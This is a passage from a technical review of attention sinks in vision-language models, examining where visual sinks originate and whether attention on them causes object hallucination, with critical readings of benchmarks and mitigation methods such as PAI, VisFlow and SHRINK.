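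The second feed-forward block then makes the hidden states of the language-model sinks much more similar to that of the beginning-of-sequence token, the text sink. When the researchers made the sink tokens skip this block, both the similarity and the attention they received fell substantially, while the average benchmark score barely changed (52.8, compared with 52.7). The block is therefore an important cause of these sinks, although the similarity starts to develop slightly earlier.

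This matches how text models form sinks. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* finds that, in each of several language model families, massive activations first appear in one layer, and attributes them to that layer's feed-forward block and the normalisation before it. A VLM would inherit such a layer from its language model, and any image token with a suitable hidden state could set off the same process.

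### Changing the language model

If the language model determines whether visual sinks form, replacing it should change them even when the encoder stays the same. Dengjia Zhang and colleagues provide the closest comparison, between two InternVL models with the same vision encoder. The language model is Qwen2.5 in InternVL3-8B and Qwen3 in InternVL3.5-8B. On V\*, visual sinks receive 2% of the attention within the image with Qwen2.5 and 24% with Qwen3. The table shows this share for six of the ten models.

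| Model | Language model | V\* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5 | 2% | 7% | 4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3 | 24% | 41% | 28% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | Qwen3 | 8% | 10% | 7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3 | 66% | 69% | 71% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3 | 73% | 76% | 78% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3 | 12% | 17% | 20% |

The large gap between the two InternVL models on all three benchmarks is good evidence that the encoder alone does not determine the strength of visual sinks. However, the comparison is not controlled, because each model has its own projector and training, and InternVL3.5 ran with a system prompt for step-by-step reasoning. Suharitdamrong and colleagues also found strong sinks among the video tokens of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, so not all models built on Qwen2.5 lack them.

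Visual sinks also vary with model size. They take 12% of the attention within the image in Qwen3-VL-2B and 66% in Qwen3-VL-8B, and InternVL3.5 shows a smaller difference in the same direction. But the share is higher in Qwen3-VL-4B than in the 8B model, so the pattern looks more like a threshold between 2 and 4 billion parameters than a steady rise. Because it comes from only three sizes in one family, differences in training could also explain it.

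The table also contains evidence that visual sinks do not come from the language model alone. Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B both use a Qwen3 language model of about the same size, but their shares on V\* are 66% and 24%. Something in the encoder, the projector, the training or the input format must account for the difference. The number of image tokens may contribute, because the threshold for a sink, 100 times an even share, is lower when an image has more tokens.

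### Position encoding

Most current language models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates pairs of dimensions in each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position. The logit between a query at position *i* and a key at position *j* then depends on the distance between them:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^{\top} R_{j-i}\, k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $R_{j-i}$ is the combined rotation and *d* is the length of the key. Logits tend to fall as the distance grows, which suits text, where nearby words usually matter more.

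A VLM's input lists the image patches row by row, followed by the question. In LLaVA-1.5, the top-left patch is 575 positions further from the question than the bottom-right one. Under RoPE, attention tends to decay with distance, which favours the bottom of the image. *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* (2024) linked this decay to hallucinated objects, and *MCA-LLaVA* (2025) named the result "image alignment bias". *ASAP* (2026) also attributes the imbalance to RoPE rather than to the patches' content. *C²RoPE* (2026) reports that attention gathers on a small group of tokens at the lower right, while most of the others receive little.

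*What Drives Attention Sinks?* (Xiaofeng Zhang, Yuanchao Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies massive activations and RoPE in VLMs. According to Dengjia Zhang and colleagues, it attributes visual sinks to rotary decay.

Decay can explain a general tilt of attention towards the lower right, but not why a few isolated patches receive so much of it. For a patch to receive 100 times as much attention as its neighbour in a given head, its logit must be higher by ln 100, or about 4.6. A gradual decline with distance does not produce a jump that large between patches one position apart. Decay could still influence which of several similar patches becomes the strongest sink.

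Another explanation, drawn from text models, is based on position. Ruscio (2025) notes that standard RoPE leaves the first token unrotated, which makes it a convenient fixed target for attention. When text comes first, no image token has this advantage. Sinks also form without RoPE. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, studied models that instead add a learned vector for each position. They traced the sink to this vector interacting with a learned query bias and the structure of the key matrix. Models lacking any one of these components still formed sinks. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* finds that RoPE destroys the text sink once the input exceeds the training length, while the sink stays stable without RoPE.

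Position may matter more inside the encoder. *Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers* traces the sinks in DINOv2 to the four corner patches, whose position vectors are nearly identical (cosine similarity of 0.97) and unlike those of the other patches. The sinks in CLIP and SigLIP follow different patterns. In the VLM Pixtral-12B, Dengjia Zhang and colleagues found a single visual sink at a fixed place in the grid in almost every layer. This suggests that position plays a role, though the cause could be in either the encoder or the language model.

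### Does the encoder supply the candidates?

One possible explanation for these findings is that the encoder and projector supply uninformative candidate tokens, and the language model determines whether any of them becomes a sink. LLaVA-1.5 fits this well, because its future sinks are nearly identical across images when they enter the language model, and a feed-forward block then turns them into sinks. The LLaVA-OneVision example also fits well, because its future sinks already stand out in the encoder's output. The InternVL comparison fits too, if Qwen3 converts candidates that Qwen2.5 doesn't.

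Candidates are probably tokens that point in a particular direction, one that the language model's feed-forward blocks turn towards the text sink. A lack of information does not make a token a candidate. Fan, Tong and colleagues found that about 30% of the image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B are "dead", in that they are nearly identical across images and deleting them raises the average benchmark score from 52.7 to 53.7, yet they receive very little attention. The language-model sinks do hold some information about the picture, according to Choi and colleagues' probes.

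Newer models are harder to fit into this account. Fan, Tong and colleagues found no repetitive clusters of image tokens in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 or Qwen3-VL, yet Qwen3-VL-8B has strong visual sinks. A cluster analysis could miss a group of four sinks among thousands of tokens, so this result doesn't rule out ready-made candidates. However, the sinks in Qwen3-VL appear about halfway through the network, so the language model has many earlier layers in which it could create the candidates itself. The combined account is therefore plausible for the LLaVA models but untested for Qwen3-VL.

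Training every combination of several encoders and language models would separate the explanations. Researchers could pair each of CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2 with each of Vicuna, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, then train all nine pairs several times with the same projector design, training data and prompts. Luo and colleagues trained four pairs, but each had a different language model, so their results cannot separate the language model's effect from the encoder's.

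The grid should record both how much attention the sinks receive and which patches they occupy. A further test would shuffle the image tokens after the projector, so that each patch keeps its content but takes a new position in the sequence. The explanations lead to different expectations:

| Main origin | New encoder, same language model | New language model, same encoder | Shuffled image tokens |
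|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | Attention share and patches both change | Little change | Sinks move with their patches |
| Language model | Little change in attention share | Attention share changes | No clear prediction |
| Rotary position encoding | Little change | Little change if both use the same encoding | Sinks stay at the same positions |
| Encoder supplies candidates, language model converts them | Different patches become sinks | Attention share changes, mostly among the same patches | Sinks move with their patches |

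Without new training, researchers could replace the input vector of an ordinary image token in Qwen3-VL-8B with that of a token that later becomes a sink. If the altered token also became a sink halfway through the network, the original sink token was already a candidate when it entered the language model. If it did not, the language model must depend on the token's surroundings or position to create the sink.

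## Whether attention on sinks causes hallucination

Many methods for reducing hallucination in VLMs rest on the idea that sinks help to cause it. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Clearly Before Answering*, set out this idea for image tokens, and *SAGE* applies it to sinks in the text that the model writes. Their accounts amount to a chain of four steps:

1. The model gives much of its attention to tokens with little content.
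2. The relevant parts of the picture therefore receive too little.
3. Language habits fill the gap, so the model falls back on which words usually occur together in its training data.
4. The model names an object that would be usual in such a scene but is absent from this one, such as a microwave in a kitchen.

There is good evidence that many VLMs give a large share of their image attention to a few tokens, and that they sometimes name objects based on learned associations rather than the image. It is much less certain that the two are connected. *KVSmooth* (2026), which proposes its own method for reducing hallucination, points out that earlier work reduced the attention on sinks without explaining why sinks would trigger hallucinations.

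### Blind tokens

*Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees* (Woo, Kim et al., 2024) makes an early version of the argument. It reports that LLaVA-1.5 and another VLM, InstructBLIP, concentrate their attention on a few image tokens, which it calls "blind tokens", even when every pixel of the picture is the same. To find these tokens, the paper selects the layers that attend most to the image, averages each image token's attention over all heads in those layers, and picks out every token whose average is more than one standard deviation above the mean.

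They then set some of the image tokens to zero and recorded the model's yes-or-no answer. Zeroing the blind tokens hardly changed the answer, while zeroing all the others often left "yes" and "no" about equally likely. The comparison is uneven because few tokens lie that far above the mean, so the second condition deletes most of the picture. The result also fits poorly with the causal chain. If blind tokens took attention needed to detect the object, zeroing them should have freed some of it and changed the answer, although a zeroed token stays in the sequence and can still receive attention.

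Their method, AvisC, runs the model twice for each new word, once with the whole image and once with only the blind tokens. If the two runs give logits $\ell$ and $\ell^*$, the model chooses its word from

$$\ell' = (1+\alpha)\,\ell - \alpha\,\ell^*$$

with α = 2.5 for LLaVA-1.5. As an invented example, suppose "yes" leads "no" by 0.5 with the whole image and by 1.0 with the blind tokens alone. The new lead is 3.5 × 0.5 − 2.5 × 1.0 = −0.75, so the answer becomes "no".

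On the easiest POPE questions about COCO images, AvisC raised accuracy from 82.3% to 88.7% in one model and from 84.5% to 87.9% in the other. On the adversarial questions, the gains were 8.4 and 0.4 points. These gains don't show that blind tokens caused the errors. A model that receives only blind tokens has almost no information about the image, so its output is mostly a guess based on the question. Subtracting that guess reduces the model's reliance on language patterns, regardless of where its attention went.

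### Concentrated attention in wrong answers

Chen, Zhu and colleagues compared faithful and hallucinated answers on MME. They used gradients to estimate how much each attention weight contributed to the answer, then used a Gini score to measure how concentrated these contributions were across tokens. The score is 0% if all tokens have equal shares and close to 100% if one token has everything.

| Measure | Faithful | Hallucinated | Ratio |
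|---|---|---|---|
| Gini score | 2.85% | 4.88% | 1.71 |
| Share of the top token | 2.40% | 4.29% | 1.79 |
| Share of the top 5 tokens | 10.79% | 19.32% | 1.79 |
| Share of the top 10 tokens | 20.09% | 35.82% | 1.78 |

A model that focused tightly on the right object would also score high for concentration, so a high score doesn't show that attention is on sinks. The figures are also hard to reconcile. In LLaVA-1.5, ten tokens are 1.7% of the image. If they hold 20.1% of the total attention, the Gini score must be at least 18.4% (20.1 − 1.7). Either the researchers calculated the score differently, or they counted far fewer tokens. In the second case, attention would be spread nearly evenly over 50 to 60 tokens in faithful answers and about 30 in hallucinated ones, and the difference would lie mainly in how many tokens they counted.

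In a more informative experiment from the same paper, Chen and colleagues removed the most-attended tokens and scaled up the attention on the rest. The MME score rose steadily as they increased the number of removed tokens from two to ten, then fell. In one example, a man's head received the most attention when they removed ten tokens, but disappeared from the attention map when they removed twelve.

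This suggests that the few most-attended tokens can reduce performance. But the researchers chose tokens by attention alone, and MME also tests abilities such as recognising landmarks, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean less hallucination. When Kang and colleagues masked the visual sinks of LLaVA-1.5 on POPE, which measures hallucination, performance hardly changed.

### Do the relevant parts of the image get too little attention?

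When a model hallucinates a microwave, no image patch shows one, so the error can't come from too little attention to the microwave. The claim that too little attention causes hallucination must therefore be about the whole image or the objects that are in it.

Earlier work found that models attend less to the image when they name an absent object. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani et al., 2026) attributes this gap largely to the position of words in the caption. The study used LLaVA-1.5-7B and 5,000 COCO samples to measure attention from each object word to its 20 most-attended image patches. This attention declines as the caption goes on, and invented objects tend to come late. At most positions, words for invented objects attended to the image at least as much as words for real ones. The average over all positions was still higher for real objects, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

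A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose the image receives 10 units of attention from early words that name real objects and 11 from early words that name hallucinated ones, while for late words the figures are 4 and 5. If 80% of real objects and 20% of hallucinated ones are named early, the average is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8 for real objects and 0.2 × 11 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.2 for hallucinated ones.

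Repetition also complicates the comparison. The first mention of an object attends more to the image than later mentions do, and invented objects are more often being mentioned for the first time than real ones are. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference in attention between real and invented objects largely disappeared.

*Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* (2026) also reports no statistically significant drop in total image attention in hallucinated outputs. *When Looking Is Not Enough* (2026) describes one case in which attention to the image peaked at the layer that produced the wrong word.

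However, these totals include attention on visual sinks, so a model could give the image its usual total while moving attention from objects to sinks. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) examined where the attention goes in LLaVA-1.5-7B, using 500 COCO images. Real and invented objects had similar image attention in layers 20 to 27, where object words attend most to the image. The researchers then applied the model's output layer to the most-attended patches to see which words resulted. Patches for a real suitcase produced fragments such as "suit" and "lug", but those for invented objects did not produce the invented word.

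Next, they covered the most-attended patches and had the model describe the picture again. About two thirds of the invented objects disappeared. Many of these had come from unclear regions, such as a dark, blurry rectangle that the model had called a cell phone. The other third remained, and the attention moved elsewhere. In the larger group, the model seems to have misread a region it attended to rather than neglected the image. The smaller group is consistent with the idea that the model names some objects out of language habit. Covering random patches would show how many invented objects disappear merely because the picture has changed.

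In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much attention models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families give to the part of an image that contains the answer. They used VisualCOT, a collection of questions in which people have marked that part. The deeper layers gave the marked region much more attention than the rest of the image, even when the model answered wrongly. One wrong answer connected "logitech" with "nano receiver", probably because the words often occur together in training text.

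The researchers then darkened the parts of each picture that received little attention. Accuracy in eight models rose by an average of 5.67 points, although for four of them the attention map came from a different model, Qwen2.5-VL. The method first removes isolated patches with more than ten times the attention of any neighbour, and accuracy was 2.5 points lower without this step. These patches may well include visual sinks. If so, sinks are a problem for the attention map, but not necessarily for the model's answer.

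The questions in these accuracy tests are about text in documents and photos, so the tests are weaker evidence about invented objects. A region can also receive more attention than the others and still too little. But *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) found a similar result with other pictures. Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended to the right details of altered flags, car logos and three-legged animals, and still gave wrong answers that fit the familiar versions.

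A model can also get better at reading images while putting almost as much attention on sinks as before. When *Hawkeye* trained Qwen3-VL-8B on illegible text, the share of attention on sinks fell only from 32% to 28%, while an F1 score for recovering the correct words rose by 7.6 points on the frames analyzed.

There is some evidence on the other side. *Causally-Grounded Dual-Path Attention Intervention for Object Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2025) changed attention directly and reports that strengthening attention to the image reduced hallucination, while favouring text increased it. This is better evidence that image attention matters than a correlation would be, but it does not show that hallucinated answers start with unusually little image attention, or that sinks are the reason.

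### Sinks in the generated text

*SAGE* reports that 88.4% of hallucination errors on the COCO and HalluBench benchmarks occur within five decoding steps after a sink token. These sinks are tokens that the model has just written, so the figure is not evidence about visual sinks. *SAGE* identifies them from a fixed list of punctuation marks and the conjunctions "and", "or", "but", "so" and "yet", without measuring their attention during decoding.

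The figure means little without a base rate, the share of all tokens that come within five steps after a sink, and *SAGE* doesn't give one. Four LLaVA-1.5 captions printed in the paper allow a rough estimate. If each word (hyphenated or not) and each punctuation mark counts as one token, the captions have 138 tokens, of which 41, or 30%, come within five steps after a sink. Errors therefore do seem to cluster there, at about three times the rate expected if they were spread evenly, but four captions are a tiny sample.

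A better base rate would use only correctly named objects. Captions often introduce both correct and invented objects after a comma or an "and", so correct ones may cluster after sinks nearly as much as invented ones do. The result also depends on which word counts as the start of an error. In one of the four captions, *SAGE* corrects "a tiny blue party hat". The word "hat" is the eighth after the nearest sink, but the phrase begins at the fourth.

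*SAGE* also compared correcting attention at sinks with correcting it every ten tokens. In LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR-s was 21.3 with correction at sinks and 39.4 with the fixed schedule. Sinks occur about once every ten tokens in the four captions, so the number of corrections was probably similar and the timing matters. But at a comma or full stop, the method also has a complete phrase to check against the image, so it might work better there even if these tokens received no unusual attention.

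Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023) began this line of work with *OPERA*. They found that hallucinations often start within ten tokens after a "summary token", a generated token such as a full stop that later tokens attend to heavily. CHAIR hallucination scores also rose with the number of summary tokens already generated. But longer captions contain more summary tokens, and invented objects tend to come late in a caption, so position could explain part of the trend. *OPERA* measures attention only among generated tokens, not attention to the image.

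### Language habits and the output layer

Language habits can also cause hallucination independently of sinks. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, built the POPEv2 benchmark from 500 COCO training images. They covered one object in each image with a black patch and asked models whether the object was there. LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly answered "no" for 49% of the covered objects, and LLaVA-NeXT-7B for 66%. The 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL was correct for 94%, but the 72-billion-parameter version for only 64%, so larger models are not reliably better.

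Li and colleagues also trained linear probes to detect the objects from the model's hidden states. The probes were correct about 95% of the time, compared with 81% for the model's own answers. For a picture with a remote control, the model gave higher logits to absent objects that often appear with one, such as a TV or a laptop, than to other absent objects. The researchers conclude that hallucination comes mainly from the output layer, which turns the last hidden state into probabilities for the next word. Retraining only this layer, about 2% of the parameters, reduced hallucination in models of 2 to 72 billion parameters.

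Retraining the output layer does not change the attention weights for a given input, so hallucination can fall without any change to the sinks. It is less certain that the problem starts in the output layer. A probe has an easier task than the output layer, because it only learns to answer one question about one object, while the output layer has to handle every possible word. Retraining the last layer could also compensate for an error in an earlier layer.

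Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, raise the same objection to attention-based methods. When a method reduces hallucination by raising image attention, its developers often take this as proof that a lack of image attention was the cause. Chan and colleagues studied LLaVA-1.5-7B's tendency to answer "yes" to everything. In the last eight layers, they removed all attention to the tokens before the image, which include the text sink. This alone had a negligible effect. When they redistributed the removed attention to the image and the question, in proportion to what each already had, the yes-bias fell substantially. On Winoground, a test of captions that differ only in word order, the share of question pairs with both answers right more than doubled.

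Chan and colleagues cite earlier findings that the tokens before the image often hold over 70% of the attention. Redistributing that 70% multiplies all other weights by 1/0.3, or about 3.3, while removing it leaves them unchanged, which helps to explain the difference in results. The benefit therefore comes from larger weights on the image and the question, and what the text sink adds does little harm. On five of six benchmarks, giving all the removed attention to the question's text worked better than giving it all to the image. At least for yes-or-no questions, this is hard to reconcile with the claim that sinks cause hallucination by taking attention from the image.

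### How attention heads divide their attention

Attention patterns contain a lot of information about hallucination. In *Role-Break in Attention Heads*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) recorded how each head divides its attention among the system prompt, the image, the user's text and the text generated so far. They calculated each head's average division on faithful words, then measured how far it shifted from that average on other words. A simple linear classifier used these shifts to detect hallucinations in six VLMs on four benchmarks, with an average AUC of 0.93.

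No single shift in attention accompanied hallucination in every setting. The association between hallucination and image attention reversed between POPE questions and COCO captions, and it often differed in direction between heads of the same model. Averaging the heads in each layer made detection worse. In LLaVA-1.5-7B captions, hallucinated words fell into three clusters: one with more attention than usual on the image, one with less, and one with more on the model's own text. The explanation that sinks cause hallucination by drawing attention away from objects could fit the cluster with less image attention, but hardly the one with more.

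The system prompt, which would normally contain the text sink, was the least informative of the four sources on every benchmark. The classifier counts all image tokens together, so it can't isolate visual sinks. The researchers also say they cannot tell whether the shifts cause hallucination, result from it, or reflect self-correction by the model.

### What would settle the matter

Researchers have reported that adversarial images designed to induce extra sinks increase hallucination, but this does not show what causes hallucination in ordinary images. A decisive experiment would remove only the visual sinks, leave the text sink intact, and compare hallucination against matched controls.

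Existing experiments only partly test whether attention on sinks causes hallucination. Dengjia Zhang and colleagues edited attention keys to remove visual sinks cleanly, which left answers nearly unchanged, but their benchmarks do not measure hallucination. *Vision-Language Introspection* (2026) added sink masking to another method and found a negligible difference on POPE and MMHal-Bench, but that method already relies on heads that locate objects well, which sinks rarely dominate.

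Researchers could apply the key edit to Qwen3-VL-8B and LLaVA-1.5 while the models describe COCO images. A control would remove the same amount of attention from non-sink image tokens in the same layers. Few ordinary tokens receive as much attention as a sink, so the control would probably have to edit more tokens. A third condition would move the attention on sinks to the rest of the image, to separate the effect of removing sinks from the effect of attending more to the image.

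The experiment would need a large sample. With 500 captions and a CHAIR-s of 45, the standard error is about 2.2 points, as large as some reported gains. With 5,000 captions, it is 0.7 points. The experiment should also record caption length and the number of real objects named.

The reverse test would copy the text sink's key to random background patches. If the causal chain is right, as these new sinks absorb more attention, attention on real objects should fall and hallucination should rise. Suppose neither creating nor removing sinks changed the hallucination rate, but moving attention to the rest of the image lowered it. Then too little attention to the image would contribute to hallucination, but visual sinks would not be the cause.

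## Whether moving attention off sinks reduces hallucination

Many groups have measured how changing a VLM's attention distribution affects hallucination, and most report a reduction. These results are evidence about sinks only if the method takes attention away from sinks, and few methods do that specifically. Some raise attention on all image tokens, including visual sinks. One method multiplies the attention on visual sinks by 20 for one benchmark and cuts it by more than half for another.

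### Raising the scores of all image tokens

Liu, Zheng and Chen (2024) developed an early method called PAI in *Paying More Attention to Image*. They had noticed "text inertia", in which a model given only the part of its own caption before an invented object, without the image, often named the same object again.

PAI changes the logits, before softmax. For the token *i* that the model is currently processing and every image token *j*, it sets

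$$s'_{ij} = s_{ij} + \alpha \, |s_{ij}|$$

with α = 0.5 for LLaVA-1.5. The edit begins at roughly the depth where the text sink appears. PAI also runs the model without the image and subtracts a small multiple of that output from the normal one, which lowers the probability of words that the text alone suggests.

PAI can move attention towards visual sinks or away from them, depending on the signs of the logits, because its formula uses their absolute values. Suppose a visual sink has a logit of 8 and a patch of the relevant object has a logit of 2. PAI changes these to 12 and 3, so before normalisation the sink's weight grows about 55-fold and the patch's grows 2.7-fold. If the logits are −1 and −6 instead, the sink's weight grows 1.6-fold and the patch's grows 20-fold.

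In LLaVA-1.5, PAI cut CHAIR-s from 46.6 to 24.8. The result is very sensitive to α, the strength of the attention edit. CHAIR-s was 42.4 at α = 0.4, 24.6 at 0.5 and 7.8 at 0.6. The subtraction step was the same at all three strengths, so the sharp fall came from the attention edit. At 0.6, however, the captions' object F1 score, which falls if a caption invents objects or omits real ones, dropped from about 75 to 62.6.

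### Moving weight between tokens

VAR and AttnReal both move attention from some tokens to others. VAR takes most of that attention from the text sink. According to Leng and colleagues, AttnReal takes excess attention from words the model has already generated and gives it to the image.

VisFlow, from Tang, Zhuang and colleagues, in *Not All Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important*, treats visual sinks as a separate group:

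1. In each layer from layer 2 onwards, add up the attention that each image token receives from the other image tokens.
2. Call a token a sink if its total is more than half of the highest total, and salient if it is more than a twentieth of it.
3. Multiply the attention from text tokens to salient tokens by *k*, and to sinks by δ.
4. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.

With a multiplier $m_j$ equal to *k* for salient tokens, δ for sinks and 1 for everything else, the new weight is

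$$a'_{ij} = \frac{m_j \, a_{ij}}{\sum_n m_n \, a_{in}}$$

A separate part of VisFlow reduces attention to the system prompt and to earlier text in heads that concentrate on them.

For POPE, Tang and colleagues set both *k* and δ to 20. For CHAIR, they set *k* to 10 and δ to 0.4. An invented head shows the effect of steps 3 and 4:

| | Before | POPE settings | CHAIR settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text sink | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
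| Visual sinks | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Salient image tokens | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Other image tokens | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Other text | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Salient tokens end up with about the same share of attention in both settings, and most of their gain comes from the text sink. Attention on the visual sinks rises 20-fold in the setting used for POPE and falls almost to zero in the one used for captions. Tang and colleagues explain the difference by suggesting that sinks summarise the whole scene, which would help with POPE, while captions need finer detail. But both benchmarks test whether the model names absent objects, so the increase for POPE doesn't fit a general claim that attention on visual sinks causes hallucination.

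Selecting tokens also accounts for only part of the POPE gain. When Tang and colleagues lowered the salience threshold to zero, so that every image token counted as salient, F1 on the adversarial questions rose from 73.5 to 79.4, compared with 83.1 at the usual threshold. Boosting all image tokens gave about 60% of the improvement.

### Masking tokens and editing keys

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Hijackers*, mask text tokens instead. They argue that a few words in the user's instruction, the "hijackers", pick up a distorted version of the image and pass it on to everything the model writes. The method's only link to sinks is that the hijackers' attention maps resemble those of the vision encoder, with peaks on high-norm background patches.

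Their method, AID, first estimates how much image information each instruction token has collected. Image tokens start with a score *V* of 1 and instruction tokens with a score *I* of 0. In layer *l*, instruction token *t* gets

$$I_l(t) = \sum_{j \in \text{image}} a_{tj}\, V_{l-1}(j) + \sum_{j \in \text{instruction}} (1 + a_{tj})\, I_{l-1}(j)$$

AID then estimates how much of this each instruction token passes to the generated words and picks the two highest. It blocks those two from receiving image information, directly or through other instruction tokens, and keeps this mask only if it lowers the instruction's influence relative to the image's. The estimate counts attention but ignores the size of the value vectors, so an instruction token that attends mainly to a visual sink could get a high score while receiving very little image information.

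In LLaVA-1.5, masking the top two text tokens lowered CHAIR-s from 50.0 to 43.0, and the complete method lowered it to 41.8. Masking random instruction tokens raised it to 50.8. The choice of token clearly matters, but because the masked tokens are text, the result does not show that the patches they attend to are harmful.

Zhu and colleagues edit keys. They had found that the direction of the text sink's key affects how much attention other tokens receive. Their method, SHRINK, acts while the model generates its answer, in heads that give at least 20% of their attention to the image or at least 20% to the question. If $\hat{u}$ is the text sink's key scaled to length 1, SHRINK changes every visible key to

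$$k'_j = k_j - \beta \, (k_j \cdot \hat{u})\, \hat{u}$$

where β, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the component to remove. For two tokens *i* and *j* and a query *q*, the ratio of their weights changes by

$$\Delta \ln \frac{a_j}{a_i} = -\beta \, \frac{q \cdot \hat{u}}{\sqrt{d}} \, \big( (k_j - k_i) \cdot \hat{u} \big)$$

where *d* is the length of the key. For example, let β be 0.3 and $q \cdot \hat{u} / \sqrt{d}$ be 1, and let the components along $\hat{u}$ be 10 for the text sink, 3 for one image patch and −1 for another. The logits then change by −3.0, −0.9 and +0.3. The second patch gains on the text sink, but it also gains on the first patch, by a factor of $e^{1.2}$, or about 3.3. A visual sink whose key points the same way as the text sink's would lose attention too.

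To separate these effects, Zhu and colleagues compared SHRINK with a version that edits only the text sink's key. On five general benchmarks, SHRINK raised LLaVA-OneVision-7B's average by 3.9 points, and the sink-only version raised it by 2.4. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the gains were 1.5 and 0.6. Taking attention from the text sink therefore helps somewhat, and changing how attention is divided among the other tokens adds a further gain. They did not test a version that edits only visual sinks.

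### Training the allocation

Leng and colleagues add a small trained correction to the attention in their method, RAVE. In each layer, two learned vectors $w_q$ and $w_k$ turn every query and key into a single number, using their values before rotary position encoding so that distance does not affect the result. The logit becomes

$$s'_{ij} = s_{ij} + \phi\big( (q_i \cdot w_q)(k_j \cdot w_k) \big) \quad \text{for image tokens } j$$

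where φ turns the product into a bias. Logits for text tokens stay the same. All heads in a layer share the two vectors, so a model with 32 layers and keys of 128 numbers needs only 8,192 extra parameters. Training could use the bias to lower a visual sink's logit, but nothing in the formula refers to sinks.

RAVE raised scores by an average of 3 points over standard attention, with the largest gains in reading text, charts and documents. None of the benchmarks is devoted to hallucination. Leng and colleagues motivate the method partly with measurements on a few example inputs to Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. As the answer grows, the image's share of attention falls, but it loses that share to the generated text rather than to visual sinks.

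*RAR* (Kan, Li and colleagues, 2026) targets visual sinks more directly. It attributes poor results in the final layers to "re-sinking", in which heads return to attending to uninformative background because training on text gives their image attention little guidance. The method keeps the heads that focus on relevant regions, prunes sink heads and retains one shared head for the overall context. *RAR* reports gains on 20 benchmarks, including tests of hallucination, and 10.3% faster inference. But pruning a head removes all of its functions, so the gains could come from losing a function unrelated to sinks.

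In *MHSA*, Ding, Xie and colleagues (2026) train a small network to correct attention case by case. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the network's input is the attention from the answer token to 144 image tokens in all 28 layers and 28 heads, or 112,896 numbers. If a separate detector classifies the pattern as typical of hallucination, the network adds a correction to each number. The corrected attention is generally more concentrated. This fits poorly with the idea that concentrated attention causes hallucination, although the attention could be concentrated on the relevant object.

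Training with the detector's guidance but without correct answers lowered the POPE F1 score from 85.6 to 84.2. Training with correct answers alone raised it to 88.5, and using both raised it to 93.0. Making the attention look less like a hallucination is therefore not enough without correct answers.

### Scores on hallucination benchmarks

The table also includes Attention-space Contrastive Guidance (ACG), from *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (Jo, Bae and Kim, 2026). In each layer, ACG computes the attention output for the current token with and without the image tokens, then pushes the output further from the version without them. It does not select or penalise sinks. Lower CHAIR-s scores are better.

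| Method | Model | Benchmark | Without | With | Does it target visual sinks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAI | LLaVA-1.5 | CHAIR-s | 46.6 | 24.8 | No |
| VisFlow | LLaVA-1.5 | CHAIR-s | 20.0 | 15.0 | Yes, lowers their attention |
| VisFlow | LLaVA-1.5 | POPE adversarial, F1 | 73.5 | 84.4 | Yes, raises their attention |
| AID | LLaVA-1.5 | CHAIR-s | 50.0 | 41.8 | No, masks instruction tokens |
| ACG | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | CHAIR-s | 31.2 | 25.2 | No |
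| SHRINK | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | POPE accuracy | 61.2 | 63.1 | Only indirectly |
| SHRINK | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | POPE accuracy | 80.9 | 81.9 | Only indirectly |
| SHRINK | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | POPE accuracy | 86.3 | 86.5 | Only indirectly |
| SHRINK | Gemma-3-4B | POPE accuracy | 84.3 | 84.2 | Only indirectly |
| MHSA | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | POPE F1 | 85.6 | 93.0 | No |
| MHSA | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | CHAIR-s | 21.0 | 18.0 | No |

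VisFlow is the only method in the table that explicitly edits visual sinks, and Tang and colleagues used that part of it only on LLaVA-1.5. They left it out for MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl2, which compress the image into fewer tokens. The evidence for PAI and AID also comes mainly from LLaVA-1.5 and models of similar age. On newer models, SHRINK barely changes POPE scores for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma-3-4B, and MHSA's large gain needed labelled training data.

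SHRINK's gains on LLaVA-OneVision-7B may partly come from changes in how the model completes and formats its answers. Zhu and colleagues had the models reason before answering, and counted a response as correct only if it ended naturally and gave a clear final answer in an accepted form. The unmodified model scored 61.2% on POPE, where guessing gives 50%, so some of its errors could be unfinished or badly formatted answers. If so, SHRINK could raise the score by helping the model finish its answers, even if it didn't improve the model's vision.

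### Shorter captions

Jo and colleagues evaluated LLaVA-1.5 with two length limits to separate the effect of caption length from a real reduction in hallucination. The unmodified model had a CHAIR-s of 56.2 with up to 128 tokens and 25.2 with up to 64. Stopping the model earlier thus lowered the score by more than most methods do.

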